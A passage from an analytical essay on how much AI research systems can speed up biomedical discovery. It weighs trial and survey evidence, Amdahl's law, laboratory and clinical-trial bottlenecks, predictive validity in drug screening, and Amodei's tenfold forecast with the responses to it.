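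*Nature Medicine* published a later version with five case studies in November 2026. Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026) reports that in one of them, a blinded comparison specified in advance, OpenScientist agreed with an independent human analysis. This is a good way to test accuracy, but none of the studies compared what researchers found with and without the system, and Frontier describes the time comparison as the authors' own estimate.

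### Trials with random assignment

Scientists usually choose to use an AI tool on tasks that suit it, so their results are weak evidence of its effect on other work. Researchers solve this problem by randomly assigning who gets the AI, or which tasks scientists may use it for, and then timing everyone.

Trials of this kind in office work and programming have found modest speedups. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* tabulates published figures, including 1.3-fold for management consultants, 1.7-fold for professionals doing writing tasks and 2.2-fold for programmers with GitHub Copilot. The table also lists speedups of 75-fold to 300-fold for other mental work, one of them from FutureHouse's literature agent, PaperQA2, but none between 4-fold and 75-fold.

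The gap between the low and high figures probably has more to do with what is being compared than with the tools. The low figures include the time people spend giving instructions and reading and correcting the output. The high ones typically compare software working alone with a person working alone. All the low figures also come from older models, so the same trials would probably find larger gains today.

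Figures for physical work are just as hard to interpret. The table lists three ranges from one paper by Rapp and colleagues: 1–2, 3–6 and 15–50. Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs experiments for remote customers, is listed with both a 2-fold and a 90-fold speedup. Such figures can all be correct if they refer to different tasks or baselines, but then anyone who quotes one should state the task and baseline.

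In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work through a series of laboratory biology tasks with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the whole series, compared with five of the 76 without. The trial found no significant benefit overall, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a moderate one. It also does not show how much current models would help experienced scientists.

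A trial by METR shows why timing people is worthwhile. In early 2025, METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people's ability to judge how much time they have saved has probably improved much less.

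### What scientists say they save

This is a reason for caution about surveys, which otherwise have the advantage of covering ordinary work instead of selected demonstrations. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026) asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how much time AI saves them. The average was nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, this means that scientists do 40 hours' worth of work in about 33, a speedup of

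$$\frac{40}{40-7}\approx1.2$$

The study came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Google sells AI, so any bias would probably inflate the savings, yet the figure is far below ten. This is compatible with the high figures for single tasks, because a tool that makes a task a hundred times as fast saves only about seven hours a week if the task used to take seven. The survey also covered AI use in general, and probably few of the scientists were using a system that runs most of the research loop.

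| Evidence | What became faster | Speedup | Source of the human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in office work and programming | One task, for a person with AI | 1.3 to 2.2-fold | Timed people |
| Codreanu and colleagues' survey | A scientist's working week | 1.2-fold | Scientists' own estimates |
| Biomni's sensor analysis | One task, before checking | At least 90-fold | The senior author's estimate |
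| Kosmos | One analysis project, before checking | 130-fold | Seven users' estimates |
| OpenScientist's Alzheimer's analysis | One task, final run only | About 180-fold | A rough figure of "several weeks" |
| Robin | The mental work in one cycle | More than 430-fold | The developers' estimate |

None of the large figures comes from a trial that timed people with and without the system, and none measures useful discoveries per year. The closest evidence on the rate of useful discoveries comes from AI research, where METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace.

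### A trial that could settle it

A convincing trial would pair projects that are as similar as possible in field, type of data, difficulty and team experience. A coin toss would decide which project in each pair gets the AI Scientist. The other team should keep its usual AI tools, so that the comparison shows what the new system adds. Researchers would publish the plan in advance and report every project, including abandoned ones.

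The trial should record three things:

- Human time, including the hours spent preparing data, writing instructions, reading reports, checking claims and repeating failed runs. Technicians' hours count as well as scientists'.
- Calendar time, from the day a team receives the question until its answer passes an agreed check. If the clock stopped when the system produced a report, the trial would repeat the main flaw of the existing estimates.
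- Useful findings. An editor would put all the reports into the same format, and judges would rate them without knowing which teams had used the system. An independent laboratory would then repeat the most important results.

The judges don't need to know which teams have the AI Scientist, though the teams themselves will. People with no stake in the product should run the trial.

If the large claims are right, a trial of speed would not have to be large. Suppose two matched projects typically differ in length by a factor of about two for reasons unrelated to AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a speedup $r$ at the usual 5% threshold, the trial needs roughly

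$$n\approx\frac{7.8\,\sigma^2}{(\ln r)^2}$$

pairs, where $\sigma\approx0.7$ describes that natural variation on a logarithmic scale. A 1.2-fold speedup would require about 115 pairs and a 2-fold speedup about eight. For a 10-fold speedup the formula gives less than one pair, which nobody should take literally. But if the AI team finished first in all six of six pairs, luck alone would produce so one-sided a result, in either direction, only about 3% of the time.

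Developers could begin with projects that need only data analysis, using unpublished datasets whose main findings specialists have already confirmed. Such a trial might take a few months, and developers should be able to find participants, since Stanford University reports that more than 10,000 laboratories already use a prototype of Biomni. The trial would directly test the claims for Kosmos, Biomni and OpenScientist, but it couldn't measure the cycle time of projects that need experiments.

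Counting discoveries would require a much larger trial. If one project in five normally produces a finding that another laboratory can confirm, and the AI Scientist raises this to two in five, the trial would need about 80 projects in each group to detect the difference reliably. Many of those projects would need laboratory work, so the trial would probably take years.

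## From faster tasks to faster science: what limits the gain

A system that analyses data a hundred times as fast as a person will not finish a project a hundred times as fast, because the other steps still take as long as before. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this point in 1967 about computers that split work between processors. If a share $p$ of a project's time becomes $s$ times as fast, the speedup of the whole project is

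$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

This is Amdahl's law. Take a 12-month project with three months of reading and analysis, so that $p=0.25$. If an AI Scientist does that part 100 times as fast, the three months shrink to about a day, but nine months of other work remain:

$$S=\frac{1}{0.75+0.25/100}\approx1.33$$

| Share of project time affected | Speedup if that share becomes 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
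|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A tenfold overall gain in research speed requires speeding up steps that take at least 90% of the total time, and a hundredfold gain requires speeding up steps that take at least 99%. These minimums are enough only if those steps become instant.

Some jobs do have a large $p$. *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, an article by Long Yue on a Chinese financial news site, describes manufacturing chemists at the drug company Enveda who spent up to 75% of their time on documents. With a system based on Claude, people reviewed 1,061 pages in under three hours instead of more than 25, a cut of 89%. Claude flagged all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven they had missed. If all the paperwork shrank by 89%, these chemists would work about three times as fast, but their paperwork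 is only a small part of developing a drug.

### Where the formula misleads

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, done one after another, but in research a better hypothesis can make some experiments unnecessary. Suppose the nine months in the example consist of three rounds of experiments because the first two hypotheses are wrong. An AI Scientist that picked the right hypothesis first would need only one round, and the project would take about three months instead of 12. That is a fourfold speedup, three times what the formula predicts. Avoiding experiments in this way is probably the best reason to hope for large gains, but there is little evidence that AI systems can reliably choose good hypotheses.

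A laboratory could also test all three hypotheses at once. It would finish just as early without choosing well, but would have to pay for all three experiments. It can't run them at once when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

The formula can also overestimate the gain. If scientists do their reading while the cells grow, reading faster doesn't shorten the project. A project finishes sooner only if time is saved on its critical path, the chain of steps that determines the finishing date. Time saved elsewhere may just cause work to pile up at the next step. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, more scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown than said it had shrunk.

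### The slow steps in biology

| Step | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Growing cells | Bacteria can double in 20 minutes, human cells in about a day |
| Cloning DNA and putting it into cells | Up to a week |
| Animal experiments | Months or longer |
| Getting supplies and equipment | Days to weeks for made-to-order DNA, often months for a large instrument |
| Ethics review | Weeks to a few months |
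| Phase 1 trial | Several months |
| Phase 2 trial | Several months to two years |
| Phase 3 trial | One to four years |
| Review by the US regulator, the FDA | Roughly six months to a year |

The figures for cells and cloning come from Asimov Press. The figures for the trial phases come from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which cites the FDA. The durations for supplies, ethics review and FDA review are rough and vary between countries and projects.

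Cell growth is one delay that intelligence can't remove directly. Growing a million cells from one edited cell takes 20 doublings, or under seven hours for the bacterium *E. coli* and nearly three weeks for human cells. *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt marsh bacterium, doubles in 9.4 minutes and would need about three hours. Asimov Press suggests using it instead of *E. coli* for routine work such as copying DNA, which could save a day or two per experiment. But a biologist studying a human disease still has to wait for human cells to grow.

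Supplies limit how many experiments a laboratory can afford as well as how soon it can start. Making a single human gene costs several hundred dollars, so making 10,000 sequences of that length designed by an AI agent would cost several million. The price of made-to-order DNA fell 200-fold between 2000 and 2024, from about $20 to $0.10 per letter, but it has hardly changed since 2020. Experiments on animals or people also usually need an ethics committee's approval before they begin. An AI can draft the application in minutes, but the committee still needs time to weigh the risks.

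Clinical trials take longest. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with the alternatives in 300 to 3,000. According to the tracker, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25–30% pass phase 3. Together,

$$0.70\times0.33\times0.275\approx0.064$$

so about one drug in 16 that enters trials gets through all three phases. The phase 3 rate looks low compared with other published estimates, but most drugs fail on any estimate. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, puts the whole process at up to 15 years and $2.6 billion per drug.

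Because so many drugs fail, choosing better drugs may help more than choosing them faster. If twice as many passed phase 2 and the same share of those passed phase 3, the same number of drugs entering trials would produce twice as many treatments, even if trials took just as long.

### Why testing more candidates may not produce more drugs

Drug companies have already tried doing far more experiments. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Researchers call this trend Eroom's law. The name reverses the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, the steady doubling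 of the number of transistors on a chip.

Scannell and Bosley's explanation is that throughput matters much less than predictive validity. In their model, each candidate has a laboratory test result, $Y$, and a score for how well it would do in patients, $R$. Both are normally distributed, and their correlation $\rho$ measures the test's predictive validity. The test ranks candidates perfectly when $\rho=1$ and no better than chance when $\rho=0$.

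A company pursues the candidates whose test score exceeds a threshold $y_t$, and a candidate works if its score in patients exceeds $r_t$. The share of chosen candidates that work is

$$P(R\ge r_t\mid Y\ge y_t)$$

Testing more candidates helps because the company can set a higher threshold. If it tests 10,000 candidates for each one it pursues, rather than 1,000, it can take the best in 10,000. The table applies the model to a case in which one candidate in 100 would work in patients.

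| Predictive validity $\rho$ | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% work | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

If a test has a validity of 0.4, testing ten times as many candidates raises the success rate from 14% to 21%. Improving the validity to 0.5 raises the success rate to 23% with the original number of candidates. For a very poor test, going from 0.1 to 0.2 helps more than testing 100 times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley suggest that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 small and might not even be able to detect it.

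Screening more candidates with a poor test helps little because the top scorers mostly do well for reasons unrelated to patients. Suppose an assay measures how well cells swallow beads. The best of 100,000 drugs will be very good at making cells swallow beads, but that helps only if swallowing beads resembles the process that fails in the disease.

Running several mediocre tests in a row is a poor substitute for running one good test. Scannell and Bosley give an example in which a tenth of candidates would work and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a validity of 0.9 finds one working candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row, each with a validity of 0.6, find one for every 70, and a smaller share of the candidates they pass will work. A second test can make decisions worse if it mostly repeats the first and poorly predicts results in patients. An AI Scientist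 that confirmed every hit with five assays in the same cell line could easily make this mistake.

The model is simple, and Scannell and Bosley got mostly similar results with other distributions. Their historical explanation is harder to check. They suggest that good disease models become redundant because they lead to cures, which leaves researchers with poor models of the diseases that remain. They offer this as a hypothesis because nobody can measure predictive validity precisely without giving patients large numbers of drugs that failed in the laboratory. Approvals have risen since about 2012, which they attribute to better models of some cancers and of rare diseases with simple genetic causes. Other evidence suggests that laboratory models are often weak. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly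 cited animal studies led to randomised trials in people.

The value of Rodriques's "10x or 100x more experiments" therefore depends heavily on which experiments they are. Testing a hundred times as many drugs in a weak assay would probably produce few extra treatments. If some of the experiments went into finding assays that predict what happens in patients, every later experiment would be more useful. High throughput helps most once those assays exist. At a validity of 0.6, a hundredfold increase in throughput raises the success rate from 35% to 67%.

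### Amodei's case for a tenfold gain

The best-known optimistic forecast comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. It predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, a speedup of between 5-fold (50 years in 10) and 20-fold (100 years in 5). The 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI," which Amodei describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," arrives. He thought that could happen as early as 2026. The modest speedups that scientists report today therefore don't refute the forecast.

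Amodei accepts that poor data, the slow physical world and biological complexity are bottlenecks in biology, and he expects human constraints such as regulation to matter later. But he has in mind a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs robots or people to do them and invents new methods, rather than an AI that only analyses data that others produce.

The argument for tenfold rests on a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, which Amodei thinks drive more than half of biology's progress. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR. Amodei gives several reasons to think that more intelligence would produce them faster:

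- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.
- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor.
- Successful projects often had little money or began as afterthoughts, so a lack of resources was not what held them back.
- Most don't depend on each other, so many teams of AIs could pursue them at once.

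These reasons support the idea that ingenuity is scarce, but the figure of ten is a guess, as Amodei says. The CRISPR example is also less clear than it seems, because biologists spent much of those 25 years doing experiments to learn what the repeats did and how the enzymes worked. An AI might have shortened that work considerably, but it would still have needed experiments.

Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and some experiments have to be repeated and revised a minimum number of times because nobody can deduce the answer. Running more projects in parallel doesn't remove these delays. This is essentially Amdahl's law, with the unavoidable experiments limiting the overall speedup.

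Amodei argues that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. The statistics partly support this. The earlier formula for laboratory replicates, $16(s/d)^2$, also gives roughly how many patients a trial needs in each group. A weak drug that shifts the outcome by 0.2 standard deviations needs about 400 per group, while one that shifts it by 0.8 needs only 25. The mRNA COVID vaccines received approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. Developing a drug in about a year from start to finish would be fast enough for the forecast.

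But an effective drug can still have rare side effects. Researchers need about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, however well the drug works. They also have to wait for slow outcomes, such as loss of sight over several years. COVID trials were unusually quick because so many people were catching the virus that there were soon enough infections to compare. Strong drugs would make many trials smaller and some much faster, but a year is optimistic for most chronic diseases.

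Amodei also hopes that AI will produce cell and animal models, or simulations, that predict more accurately what happens in people. This kind of improvement matters most in Scannell and Bosley's analysis. They think the rate at which researchers create valid models may be the main constraint on drug development. If AI could raise that rate tenfold, the forecast would look much more plausible, but no AI Scientist has yet shown that it can.

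### The replies

In Asimov Press, Niko McCarty replied that many of biology's bottlenecks are physical and that AI needs better experiments before it can do what Amodei expects. For example, biologists can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it. When researchers deleted an important gene from mice in one experiment, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal. A very intelligent system might explain such results better than people can, but it would still need measurements that nobody has made. McCarty would therefore start by making common laboratory methods faster and cheaper. With more than 500,000 life scientists in the United States, even a 10% improvement in a widely used method could save millions of hours a year.

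Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist, objects more generally to comparing biology with computing. In 2007 Andy Grove, the former head of the chip maker Intel, criticised drug companies for lacking the urgency of the semiconductor industry. Lowe later coined the term "Andy Grove Fallacy" for the assumption that people can learn how an evolved system works as quickly as they can improve one they designed. Engineers know what every part of a chip is for, while biologists still don't know what hundreds of genes in *E. coli* do.

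In June, Amodei broadly agreed with Lowe about biology, calling it a "super messy evolved system", but said that AI, unlike earlier tools for organising data, is a general-purpose technology that can help people make sense of the mess (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*). He was optimistic but not confident. Lotte Bjerre Knudsen of Novo Nordisk, who led the research behind the weight-loss drug Wegovy, expected AI to improve the odds that a new medicine succeeds but promised no timetable. She said people would probably have to listen to Lowe for another ten years.

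Amodei and Lowe disagree mainly about whether the past is a good guide. Eroom's law shows that enormous improvements in tools can coincide with falling productivity. Amodei can reply that none of those tools could decide which experiment was worth doing. That is fair, but it makes the forecast depend on the AI's judgement, which is harder to test than its speed and has the weakest evidence in current systems.

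### Anthropic's tenfold aim

By 2026 Anthropic had adopted a similar goal. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026), which covers a conference in May, paraphrases the company's aim as making life-science research and development ten times as fast from start to finish. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life-sciences work, acknowledged that biology often lacks a single clear source of truth to train a model on. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, the head of the drug company Xaira, did not expect anyone to get a finished drug candidate at the push of a button soon.

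A typical drug can't reach patients ten times sooner unless clinical trials also shrink a great deal. A tenth of 12 years is about 14 months, and the three trial phases take roughly two years even at the short end of the usual ranges. But Kauderer-Abrams himself said at an earlier product launch, according to Dataconomy, that AI cannot shorten clinical trials. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* also acknowledges that many aspects of faster drug development depend more on policy and operations than on scientific capability. The tenfold aim is easier to defend for basic research, or for the stages before trials.

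Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, estimates more cautiously that tools such as Anthropic's could cut the time to bring a drug to market from about 12 years to seven or eight, according to eMarketer's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions*. That speedup of 1.5 to 1.7 times would still be a large improvement, and Narasimhan also expects better odds of approval.

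Anthropic's own projects show the same gap between tasks and timelines. The company's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations and a drug programme for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. According to Long, Claude drafted one regulatory document for Enveda in four hours instead of about three months. If those were three months of full-time work, the speedup was about 130-fold.

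The muscular dystrophy programme began at Mithril Medicine, a one-person company that Anthropic acquired. Its founder used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories and took one treatment from an idea to mouse experiments in under 18 months, with promising early results. That is fast for one person, but Anthropic does not expect to be ready for human trials before the end of 2028, about two years after it announced the mouse results, and the trials will take years more.

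### How far AI-originated drugs have got

As of October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Few had reached late trials:

| Drug | Disease | Status in late 2026 | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | FDA decision due in early 2027 | Machine learning together with simulations based on physics |
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs | First phase 3 patient dosed in September | Generative AI |
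| VRG50635 | ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles | Failed to move beyond an early trial | AI identified the candidate |

Insilico Medicine (2026) calls the rentosertib study the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Zasocitinib is further along, but people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug because its developers used physics-based simulation. There is no agreed standard for the label, and a company may use AI to choose the target, design the molecule, predict its behaviour or do all three. Any count of "AI drugs" therefore depends heavily on the definition used.

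Bilodeau reports that AI drugs have passed phase 1 more often than conventional ones, but that the advantage might not last in later phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and a well-designed molecule can be safe and still act on the wrong target. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, AI may have become good at predicting whether a molecule is tolerable, but not yet at predicting whether it works. Too few AI drugs are in late trials to tell.

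The evidence for speedups before trials is also modest. *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites a study of 15 AI-assisted drug candidates that reached trials. Five did so in under four years, compared with the usual five to six. The other ten took longer or had no reported time, and companies may have put forward their easiest projects. ITIF also cites a 2023 projection that AI could cut the time and cost of the stages before trials by 25–50%. If those stages take 5.5 years of a 12-year process, that cut in time would make the whole process 1.13 to 1.3 times as fast.

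Most of these drugs began with narrower AI tools, not with systems that run the research loop, so they are only indirect evidence about AI Scientists. Ripasudil, which Robin proposed as a treatment for dry AMD, has not yet been shown to help people with the disease. The first drugs from today's AI Scientists would probably not finish phase 3 until the 2030s.

### Policies for the later steps

ITIF proposes public investment in shared data and automated laboratories, FDA rules for AI that are stricter where the risk is higher, and drug prices high enough to reward private investment. Shared data and automated laboratories would mostly help before the first patient takes a drug, which is also where AI already helps most. ITIF notes that any drug candidate from a system like Robin must still go through rigorous trials. If AI made development much cheaper, companies could earn the same return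 at lower prices, which would weaken the case for keeping prices high.

Amodei suggests improving the trial system itself, for example through better science that makes trials cheaper or less necessary, and through new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. Regulators already have faster routes for promising drugs, but these often rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a smaller tumour, instead of longer life. If that sign has poor predictive validity, faster approval may just put an ineffective drug on the market sooner. A reasonable compromise is to approve strong drugs early and require companies to keep measuring patients' outcomes.

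Another approach is to choose patients better. Tessier-Lavigne claims that two-thirds of clinical failures happen because companies can't identify the patients who would respond. If a drug helps a quarter of patients and does nothing for the rest, the average effect in a mixed trial is a quarter of the effect in responders, and the trial needs about 16 times as many people as one that enrolls only responders. A test that picked out the responders in advance could save far more time than a faster analysis of the results. AI could plausibly help find such a test, though researchers would have to show that it works.

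Publishing more trial results would also help. Codon cites a 2018 estimate that half of all trials never report results. Researchers need those missing results to find out which laboratory models predict success in patients. Scannell and Bosley propose studying this directly, across diseases that already have effective drugs, and assembling standard collections of drugs for checking new models. A laboratory could then test a new assay on 50 drugs with known effects in people before using it to screen 50,000 unknown ones. An AI Scientist could do much of the groundwork, because most of it is comparing old laboratory data with the results of finished trials.
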